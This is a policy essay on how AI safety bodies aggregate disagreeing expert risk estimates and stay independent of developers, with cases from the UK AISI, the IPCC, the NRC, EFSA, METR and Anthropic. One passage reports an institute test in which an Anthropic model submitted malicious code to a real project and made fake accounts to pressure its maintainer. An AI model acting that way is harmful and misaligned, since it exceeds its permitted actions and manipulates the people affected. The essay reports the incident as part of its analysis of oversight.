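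Burns and Sacks are easier to compare because both served the same administration. If the Post's account is correct, the administration disqualified Burns over a past job at one developer but let Sacks keep hundreds of investments and a current job at an investment firm. Ethics rules usually treat a current financial stake as more serious than past employment. Recusal was also available for Burns, as it was for Christiano.

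A quarrel with Anthropic explains the difference better than Burns's probable pessimism does, since the same administration kept Christiano, whose fears were far better known. But Christiano was a technical adviser and Burns was going to run the centre, so the White House may have applied a stricter test to Burns.

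## How safety bodies handle disagreement among their experts

A minister who asks whether a model is dangerous needs a single answer, even when the government's experts disagree widely about the risk. Somebody has to combine their private estimates into one position, and the method determines how much that position reflects a colleague who puts the risk at 50%, like Irving, or one who puts it at 0.1%.

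### Five methods

Experts often look for wording that everyone can accept. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They agreed that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but gave no probability. If the text had said 30%, many of them would probably not have signed. Their separate comments showed how much their views differed. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted to establish that companies might need to coordinate, while Laura Weidinger objected to a "mindless race". An expert with an outlying view can also sign a consensus statement without readers knowing that the view exists. The method fails when the agreed wording is so weak that it would be true whatever happened, or when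 the group leaves out whatever it can't agree on.

Averaging gives a number, but there are several ways to average. Suppose six officials put the chance that a model will cause serious harm at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 11.4% and their median 3.5%. If the government delays any model with a risk above 5%, it delays this one if it uses the mean and releases it if it uses the median. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the odds together and take the root:

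pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

| Method | The six estimates | Highest raised to 99% | Lowest cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.4% | 19.5% | 11.3% |
| Median | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Pooled odds | 3.2% | 6.6% | 0% |

The most worried official can raise the mean estimate a lot, while the median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. If the body pools the odds, one official who is certain that there is no danger can overrule everyone else, and so can one who is certain of disaster. A body that averages its experts' estimates should therefore choose its method before collecting them.

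Publishing a range keeps the outliers visible, but it gives a lone dissenter at one end as much space as forty colleagues at the other, and a minister can quote whichever end is convenient. Readers may also mistake uncertainty for disagreement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3 times. That interval shows how unsure the team was about the speedup, not how far its members disagreed with each other.

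The British government paper *Future risks of frontier AI* offered five scenarios for 2030 instead of a range of probabilities. It said that many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out. Ministers can use the scenarios to look for policies that would work in all five, but not to decide how much to spend guarding against the worst one.

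A safety body can also adopt the majority's position and record the objections. This preserves the dissenters' reasons, which are usually more useful than their estimates. It fails if dissenting damages experts' careers, or if managers file the objections and nobody reads them.

Finally, a body can fix its decision rule before the test. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. An expert whose estimate of AI risk is far from the others' can influence such a rule while it is being written, but that estimate doesn't affect the count of operations afterwards. However, a fixed rule may measure the wrong thing. A developer that learns to train models more efficiently could build a more dangerous model and still stay below the threshold.

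### The British institute's letter

On 29 November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the two directors of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, which Downing Street published the next day. In its main sentence they warned that, on the current course, human oversight and control of AI could fail to keep pace with what the technology can do, and that significant harm might follow. They wrote that they "believe" this but "remain highly uncertain" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

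"We believe" presents this as a judgment rather than a test result. When the UK government set up the institute in 2023, the founding document attributed the fear of losing control to some experts. Three years later, the institute's directors expressed that fear as their own. "We" presumably means the institute, but readers can't tell from the sentence whether nearly all of its staff would have agreed with it or only a narrow majority.

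"Highly uncertain" might describe the future or the directors' confidence in their own reasoning. "Could" commits them only to a possibility. "On the current course" makes the claim conditional, so it would not be false if governments changed course and nothing went wrong. "Significant" harm might mean a wave of bank fraud or the end of humanity.

Irving's 50% is much easier to dispute because it concerns one specific outcome, everyone's death. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% also sets a time limit of ten years. Both Irving and an AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could have signed the directors' sentence. That makes it a good consensus statement but a poor guide for a prime minister, who has to guess whether "could" means 2% or 60%.

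There are decent reasons for leaving the number out. The directors may not have had one they could defend, and newspapers would have printed a percentage without its conditions. But the directors could have described the disagreement without a number, for example by adding whether most of their senior researchers thought the outcome more likely than not, or thought it unlikely.

Other parts of the letter are firmer. *Burnham* (Self, 2026), an article for Politics.co.uk, quotes the directors as saying that "there is no reliable evidence" that today's methods of keeping AI safe will still work on much more powerful models. A critic can answer this by producing the evidence. The claim is weaker than it may sound, though, because a lack of evidence that the methods will work is different from evidence that they will fail.

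The directors also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI progress might arrive only once the acceleration was under way. This may well be right, and it is a reason to act early. But no reassuring test result could refute it, so officials who use this argument should say what they would accept as a sign that the danger was receding. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, discusses what evidence would help governments track AI research done by AI. It also notes reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

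### What the Prime Minister did with it

On the day the letter was published, Burnham was due to appear before the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that he read out the directors' main sentence in full, including "highly uncertain". He also quoted their statement that it was highly uncertain how far AI would take over its own development.

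He added that the prospect of AI building better AI without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript these words are his own, but *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, attributed them to the institute.

The official press notice, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), contained even fewer hedges. It quoted Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", without the words "highly uncertain". One passage was more careful, saying that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development needs few or no people. Burnham went further in another remark to the committee, quoted in Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026): "We're at the tipping point", he said, beyond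 which AI could do serious damage.

A prime minister may reasonably be more alarmed than his advisers, and Burnham had reasons for alarm beyond their advice. Hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier, apparently with the help of AI. In an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said his intervention came from conversations with AI companies and other leaders as well as from the institute. He also asked for the letter to be published, so anyone could compare his words with the directors'.

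He used it to announce a cabinet committee on AI and four principles for an international agreement. One principle was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. All of these measures could affect every developer, though none penalised a particular company.

Hubinger's personal estimate had produced a milder response. After he gave his figure in September, MPs questioned Burnham about the dangers of AI, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The cyberattack makes it impossible to know how much of the change was due to the letter. Still, politicians can use a belief more easily once an institution has adopted it, so it matters how the institution arrived at it.

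### The International AI Safety Report

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published that February, had more than 100 contributors. Bengio chaired it and led the group that wrote it. A panel of advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on the drafts, as did outside reviewers. The writers had full discretion over the content, so a government could not remove a sentence it objected to.

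This protects the report from ministers, but it gives the chair and lead writers a lot of influence over how to describe a dispute. They mostly attribute views to groups. On loss of control, they reported that experts disagree widely about how likely it is, and gave no probability of their own. Other neutral bodies write in the same way. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, has written that "some experts argue" that future AI systems could evade human control, and that it is uncertain how likely or serious this would be.

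Writing "some experts" is a fair way to include an outlier's view, whether it is alarming or reassuring. But the phrase could refer to three people or to half the field. The writers could give the proportions if there is a good survey, or say that there isn't one.

The 2024 interim version also had a short section for differing views, where one national representative objected that the report's language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bound to be negative. Readers could see the objection and judge the language for themselves, and the writers did not have to weaken every paragraph to satisfy one person.

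Politicians sometimes keep the hedges in such reports when they cite them. Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, cited the 2025 edition in a letter as a warning that "we must consider the possibility" of risks from the models themselves, wording about as cautious as the report's.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of outside experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities and have a formal way to raise an alarm. The panel has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission selects them for their expertise in AI, their independence from AI providers, and their ability to work diligently and objectively. The Commission must also ensure a fair balance of men and women and of countries, but the Act doesn't require a balance between people who are worried about AI and people who are not.

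The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground covers models below the computing threshold, which partly makes up for how crude that threshold is. An alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to, and the panel can't order a company to do anything.

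Requiring members to give reasons about a particular model limits how much general fear of AI can influence a decision. A member who thinks AI will probably kill everyone still has to explain what is wrong with this model, and those who think such fears are silly have to answer any colleague who finds a fault in it.

The Act has no rule on minority views. Under the Commission's standard rules for its expert groups, members who vote against an opinion may attach a document with their reasons. If the scientific panel approved an alert by 31 votes to 29, the AI Office would learn from such an attachment that nearly half the experts were unconvinced. But if 29 members wanted an alert and 31 did not, the 29 would have no alert to attach their reasons to. Any body that records dissent only when it issues a document will record objections to acting but not to doing nothing. The panel could avoid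 this by publishing a short record of the alerts it considered and rejected.

### How the IPCC words uncertainty

Climate scientists have had longer to work on the problem. The IPCC's guidance asks authors to keep two things apart. Confidence, from "very low" to "very high", depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, and each term has a fixed meaning:

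| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

On this scale, Irving would rate human extinction "about as likely as not", and the median AI researcher would rate it "very unlikely". The British directors' "could" is consistent with every row except perhaps the last. Their "highly uncertain" might correspond to low confidence, but an IPCC author would have had to say whether the evidence was thin, the experts disagreed, or both.

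Readers can misunderstand probability terms even when the terms have official definitions. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues reported an experiment in which people in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probabilities they thought the authors meant. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the official definitions. People did better when the numbers appeared next to the words, and a safety institute could easily include the numbers in its own reports.

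The IPCC has also shown how a consensus can leave out extreme outcomes. Its 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The IPCC left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because it thought the published research was too thin to put a figure on it. It disclosed this, but many readers took 59 centimetres, the highest figure the experts could agree on, for the worst case.

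*Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis*, an IPCC report, gave a likely range for sea level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. It also included a warning that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists understand the ice sheets so poorly. The outlying view was kept out of the main estimate but included in the summary for policymakers. An AI body could do the same with the views of a colleague who expects catastrophe or one who expects progress to stall.

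Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the summaries slow to produce and rather cautious. Ministers find it hard to disown a text that their own officials have approved, but a report on AI that took years to approve would describe models no longer in use.

### A nuclear inspector's dissent

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who think the agency has made a technical mistake can object through its formal Differing Professional Opinions programme. The employee submits the objection in writing. It goes to a small panel of colleagues who did not work on the decision, and the employee can suggest members. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top permanent official. When the case is over, the employee can ask the NRC to publish the documents.

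Michael Peck used the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) formal dissent procedure in July 2013. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station on the California coast. New research had suggested that three nearby faults could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquakes considered in its licence. Peck argued that the licence required the plant to shut down until its owner showed that important equipment would keep working. The NRC thought the plant was safe because engineers had already analysed its response to a larger earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri.

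The panel and the manager rejected Peck's objection, and the agency turned down his appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running, and Peck continued to work for the NRC, as an instructor.

The expert lost, but he got more than most dissenters do. His colleagues had to answer his argument in writing, which left a record that a private conversation with a manager would not have. Once the papers were public, outsiders could read both sides and see that the dispute was largely about which earthquake the licence required the owner to use, and much less about how hard the ground would shake.

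The programme has two weaknesses that would matter for AI. Managers judge complaints about their own agency's decisions, so a rejection is not strong evidence that the employee was wrong. Peck's case also took about 14 months. A tester who objected to clearing an AI model would need an answer in days, since the developer might otherwise release and replace the model before the appeal.

Britain's institute doesn't seem to have published a comparable procedure. The Civil Service Code lets officials report requests to act improperly, including to the Civil Service Commission. But a colleague who calls a deleted log file an accident hasn't broken the Code, so a tester who thinks the deletion was deceptive has nothing to report under it.

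### When food scientists disagree

The expert panels of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, decide by majority, and EU law requires EFSA to publish minority opinions. If EFSA's conclusions differ substantially from those of another EU agency or a national authority, the two bodies must either resolve the difference or publish a joint document that explains the contested science.

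EFSA has used both rules for bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings. In 2010 its panel kept the safe daily intake at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. One member dissented, arguing that the uncertainties were large enough to call the limit temporary. In 2015 EFSA cut the limit to 4 micrograms and did call it temporary. In 2023 it cut the limit to 0.0002 micrograms, 20,000 times lower than the 2015 limit.

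Germany's risk assessment institute proposed a daily intake limit for bisphenol A (BPA) 1,000 times higher than the one set by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The European Medicines Agency also disagreed with EFSA's method. The agencies published documents explaining where they differed. Much of the dispute was about whether a change in the immune cells of mice was a good enough sign of harm to people. The EU later banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

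The 2010 dissenter now looks far-sighted, although most minority opinions probably turn out to be wrong and get less attention afterwards. The joint documents are the better example for AI, because each body had to identify the step at which it disagreed with the other. If the British and American testing bodies reached different conclusions about the same AI model, a company and a minister would want to know whether the bodies had run different tests or interpreted the same results differently.

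### What serving officials may say

All of these procedures let experts express disagreement in a controlled way. Officials can also say what they think in public, but Britain makes that difficult. Under the civil service's rules, officials must get clearance before they publish or broadcast anything that draws on their official work, and they should avoid commenting on controversial matters that their ministers are responsible for. These rules cover the institute's civil servants, and Irving was following their spirit when he declined to give a p(doom) "as a civil servant".

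Parliament learns only a little more. Under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, officials appear before select committees on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. The institute gave evidence in October 2026, on the same day as former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The former employees could tell MPs how frightened they were, but the rules discouraged the officials from going beyond the evidence to give personal opinions about policy.

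MPs have sometimes struggled to meet them. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee studying AI and the workforce complained that it had asked to meet the institute in July and heard nothing definite for almost two months. It was then offered a date during a recess.

Outside advisers have more freedom to speak publicly. In 2009 the home secretary dismissed David Nutt, the unpaid chair of the government's advisory council on drugs, after Nutt argued publicly that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than several illegal drugs. The following year the government issued principles that recognise the right of independent scientific advisers to speak publicly about their work. Those principles would apply to an academic on an advisory board, but not to a tester on the institute's staff.

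American officials have more legal protection when they speak for themselves. Since *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts have weighed a public employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on public matters against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), however, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what employees say as part of their jobs. A federal AI tester who writes a newspaper article about extinction in the evening may therefore have more constitutional protection than one who puts the same warning in an official report. (Whistleblower laws may still protect the report.)

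Practice also depends on the agency. After the NASA climate scientist James Hansen complained in 2006 that press officers were trying to restrict what he said, NASA adopted a policy that let its scientists give personal views as long as they made clear they were not speaking for the agency. Such disclaimers are honest, but journalists tend to leave them out of headlines.

The case for keeping personal views private is strongest for officials who test AI models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's red team needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations. In the same release, Jade Leung said that the institute's job was to "cut through speculation with rigorous science". A company that disliked a result like this could dismiss it more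 easily if the head of the red team had just told a newspaper that AI would probably kill everyone, as could campaigners if the head had called the danger a fantasy.

But beliefs that staff don't announce still tend to become public. Irving published his 50% estimate within months of leaving, and readers may now wonder how many of his former colleagues agree. If the institute had been open about the range of opinion among its staff, it would have had less to explain.

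Central banks are open about disagreement among their policymakers. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, and members defend their votes in speeches. The US Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' interest-rate forecasts as anonymous dots on a chart, so readers can see outliers but not whose they are. People still take both banks seriously, although central bankers regularly get data that show who was right, which AI officials mostly lack.

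A safety institute could publish a similar chart each year, showing each senior researcher's anonymous estimates for a few precisely defined events, with a paragraph on why the estimates differ. The chart would show what the government's advisers believe, though it would be poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. Newspapers would probably lead with the highest estimate, but a minister or a company could look at the others.

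## What independence from AI developers requires

A developer can influence the people who check its work by paying or hiring them, choosing which models they see, and deciding what they may publish. None of this depends on what they believe about AI. Testers who think AI will probably kill everyone and testers who think such fears are silly may both want a job at Anthropic one day, and both need the company's permission to examine its newest model.

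### Who pays the testers

A single official can deal with a financial stake fairly easily by selling shares, as Hogarth did. That does not help when a whole team of evaluators relies on money from the company it evaluates.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company to attack its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly. The company said that the money should come from governments or a shared pool, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

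A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out a test of independence. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably passes the financial part, because even $200 million a year would be a tiny fraction of its roughly $70 billion revenue. It is less likely to pass the operational part. Its programmers use Claude and its consultants help clients adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude would be awkward for its main business.

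METR, which has also assessed Anthropic, took no payment for its work there in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. That is a much smaller tie, but a nonprofit that refuses fees has to find donors and can afford fewer staff. METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people.

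Public funding would end the dependence on fees. But the British institute's annual budget is less than half of what Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation each year, and the institute has to cover every developer.

### Matt Clifford's two jobs

For a few weeks in 2026, Matt Clifford was due to hold a senior public post and a job at an AI developer at the same time. He had chaired Britain's publicly funded agency for high-risk science, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), since it began in 2022, and had also advised the prime minister on AI. On 2 September the public learned that he was joining Anthropic, and he intended to stay at ARIA.

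Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister two days later. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she described the Anthropic job as a global lobbying role. She called the combination "a clear conflict of interest", since much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. Onwurah asked what protected ARIA's independence, what assessment officials had made, and how they would keep valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal.

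Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, before Onwurah had a reply. He said he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, and The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that the facts fit both versions. Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

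The science minister, Chris McDonald, answered most of them on 18 September. McDonald (2026) wrote that officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July and had agreed terms with him in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. The department's most senior civil servant had approved these terms. The government had therefore examined the conflict and found it manageable a month before it became public.

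McDonald let Clifford remain as interim chair until 6 November, under stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time and had to report to the department every fortnight on how the arrangements were working. Clifford had to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, and raise any public position of Anthropic's that might conflict with his duties.

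These terms show the drawbacks of recusal. If Anthropic had been the best partner for some ARIA project, the project would have had to wait or find another partner. A chair who leaves whenever AI comes up is also not much use to an agency that funds a lot of AI research. McDonald did not directly answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal. One reasonable test would be how much of the job is left once the official has withdrawn from everything the conflict affects.

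Clifford had a conflict of interest whether or not he ever did Anthropic a favour, and nobody has shown that he did. The conflict did not depend on his views on AI risk, which neither Onwurah nor McDonald mentioned.

### Waiting periods

Recusal applies while someone holds two posts. Britain relies on waiting periods for people who leave government before taking another post. Former senior officials cannot lobby the government for two years after leaving.

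Anthropic has hired several people covered by such rules. Liam Booth-Smith, Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, joined its external affairs team. He and the company confirmed that he would not lobby the British government and that other senior staff would, according to *Advice letter Liam Booth-Smith External Affairs Anthropic PBC*. He could still help Anthropic make new contacts across Europe. Sunak, whose government founded the safety institute, became a senior adviser to the company. In *Advice letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the official committee that vets such jobs accepted that the Cabinet Office knew of no specific information that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. But the committee thought it would be hard to show that everything he had seen as prime minister was out of date, and that there was a reasonable concern that he might appear to offer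 unfair access.

A ban on lobbying does little to keep testers independent, because developers value them for their technical skill rather than their access to ministers. The greater concern is that a tester hoping for a job offer may favour the developer during their last year in government. A longer ban on joining any company the tester has recently evaluated would weaken that temptation, but it would be expensive for both the government and the tester. Suppose the government pays a tester £120,000 a year and a developer would pay £400,000. If the government keeps paying the salary through a one-year ban, it spends £120,000 on someone who is doing no work, and the tester still gives up £280,000. For someone planning to spend two years in government, that is like a pay cut of £140,000 a year, and many would not apply.

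### The questions about Yoshua Bengio

The questions about Bengio concern the British government and research nonprofits more than developers, but his case is a useful contrast with Clifford's. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), the government announced in April 2025 that it would award a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded in Quebec. The first reason it gave was that Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and needed researchers and writers who answered to him. Officials prepared the conflicts assessment that the law requires. When asked in the House of Lords to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

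In July 2025 the government also named Bengio to the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund run by the UK institute and financed by government, industry and philanthropists. Bengio leads one of the 60 projects it supports, at LawZero, another nonprofit he founded. The grant, worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, goes to LawZero, not to him.

The government told the Lords in October 2026 that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". This rules out the most direct concern, that Bengio voted for his own grant. The question also covered which interests board members had declared and what recusal arrangements applied, but the published answer addressed neither. It is also not known whether the board helped decide what kind of research the fund should look for. The first call for proposals appeared on the day the government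 announced the board, so members could have influenced it only if officials had consulted them beforehand.

If they had, and LawZero then applied, Bengio had a conflict that somebody should have managed. If they hadn't, this particular concern doesn't apply. Nothing published shows which is true, and Kahl presents these as questions for the institution, "not allegations against the scientist". The public knew about both of Clifford's jobs and could see that they clashed, but in Bengio's case it knows the posts and the sums of money without knowing the fact on which a conflict would depend. A newspaper that listed both men as examples of conflicts of interest would be treating a gap in the government's answer as evidence against Bengio.

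The government could close most of the gap with a one-paragraph explanation. It has good reason to, because otherwise people who dislike Bengio's pessimism will supply their own. A scientist who thought AI risk was exaggerated, and whose laboratory won a grant from a fund he advised on promoting AI, would face the same questions and deserve the same benefit of the doubt.

### The UN's scientific panel

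Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. In September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation that found the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). In response, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

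The United Nations says the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. This is compatible with Ahmed's finding. A scientist may take orders from nobody and still run a research group that depends on a donor who has invested in an AI developer. The scientist might then hesitate to write something that would hurt the donor's investment, or might not know about the investment at all.

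The UN's acknowledgement puts this case somewhere between Clifford's and Bengio's. According to Kahl, the UN chose the members from more than 2,600 applicants, assessed their declarations of interests before nominating them, and agreed remedies such as recusal where necessary. This process is meant to find conflicts, so admitting to some is not a scandal in itself. To show that donors had influenced the panel's report, a critic would need to know which members had the ties, whether the donors still stood to gain, and what those members wrote about the companies.

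The panel has made this harder by saying little about its safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues that neither the report nor the panel's founding documents explain how the panel secures independence from companies or states. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces the omission to governments that could not agree on the panel's principles and adopted a vague resolution. At the IPCC and IPBES, by contrast, member states collectively decide the rules on conflicts of interest.

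Before the UN created the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended choosing experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Even that demanding rule might not have covered the links Ahmed found, because a shared donor is an indirect tie.

### Keeping a company's goodwill

Britain's institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A developer that resents a report can withhold its next model, hand it over too late for proper tests, or stop providing engineers to explain how it works. The institute would then have little to tell ministers about that company, and would look less useful when they next set its budget.

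In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the decision had raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review advanced AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe 17 days in which developers' goodwill proved insufficient, probably referring to this episode. The refusal showed the institute and every other developer that a company could say no, though there is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute for anything.

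This pressure can change how testers behave even if they care only about safety. Suppose the institute finds a moderate fault and thinks publishing it would do 1 unit of good. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that the company would respond by withholding its next five models, and it values testing each one at 2 units. The expected loss from publishing is 20% of 10 units, or 2, which is more than the good it would do, so the institute doesn't publish.

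If the head of the institute is much more worried about future models and values each test at 5, the expected loss from publishing rises to 5. A less worried colleague who values each test at 0.5 would expect to lose only 0.5 and would publish. The official most afraid of AI may therefore have the strongest reason to stay on good terms with the company, which is the opposite of what developers usually complain about.

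The institute does publish unflattering results. In October 2026, a month after Anthropic's refusal, its report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* described a test in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute repeated the scenario with newer Claude models, so it still had access to some of them. This is only moderate evidence of independence, because the incident happened during the institute's own test and would have been hard to hide.

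A legal right of access would reduce the 20% in the example to nearly zero. The European Commission has such a right under the AI Act, and Britain could legislate for one. But a company that must cooperate may do only what the law demands, and its lawyers may argue about what that is. It may also release its models in Britain later than elsewhere. A testing body that now gets a lot of informal help could therefore lose more by becoming a regulator than one that gets little.

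### What METR could not publish

METR got better access than most governments do. Its team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on how fast the company's models were improving. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

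Readers can still see part of the case for METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Scores on Anthropic's version of a standard index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Someone who doubts the estimate would want to examine the redacted material, which included important intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks.

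Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its redacted evidence is stronger than what it published. A sceptic could guess that it is weaker, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Neither can check, so readers have to rely on their trust in METR's staff. The staff's personal views on AI risk then matter far more than they would if the data were public.

The agreement gave METR some protection. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what was missing. It could also criticise the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

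Anthropic also influenced what METR studied. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion about this, so the change may have had an innocent explanation, but the public can't find out whether it did. Bot Mutiny notes that METR acknowledged another pressure, which is that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies let it in again.

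METR had been even more candid about this after an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* disclosed that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR had also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good editing, but the possibility of silent withdrawal is more worrying. If eight companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst results withdrew, readers would see six reassuring cases and have no reason to suspect there had been more. All four companies that METR named stayed, but outsiders could not have known if a fifth had joined and withdrawn.

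Before the November report, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control over AI is too young for audits that rest on private judgment. Researchers have no settled way to measure the danger, so they need to see one another's evidence to develop one.

A guarantee of publication would stop a company from burying results, but the company might then show evaluators less. Some secrets are also dangerous to publish, such as a working method for attacking a hospital. A more practical rule would let an evaluator give the complete report to a government body authorised to read it, and publish a version without the hazardous or commercially valuable parts. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full METR report. Either approach would help legislators more than the public,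 who would still rely on someone else's reading of the evidence.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe help large developers

Developers can also influence officials through argument. In October 2025 David Sacks, then in government, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he thought was hurting startups. If he was right, an official who shares Anthropic's fears might unknowingly be helping it against its competitors.

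The economics behind the accusation are sound. A safety law that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company that brings in $20 billion and 20% from one that brings in $100 million. The large company might welcome the law even if it thought the danger was imaginary.

Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

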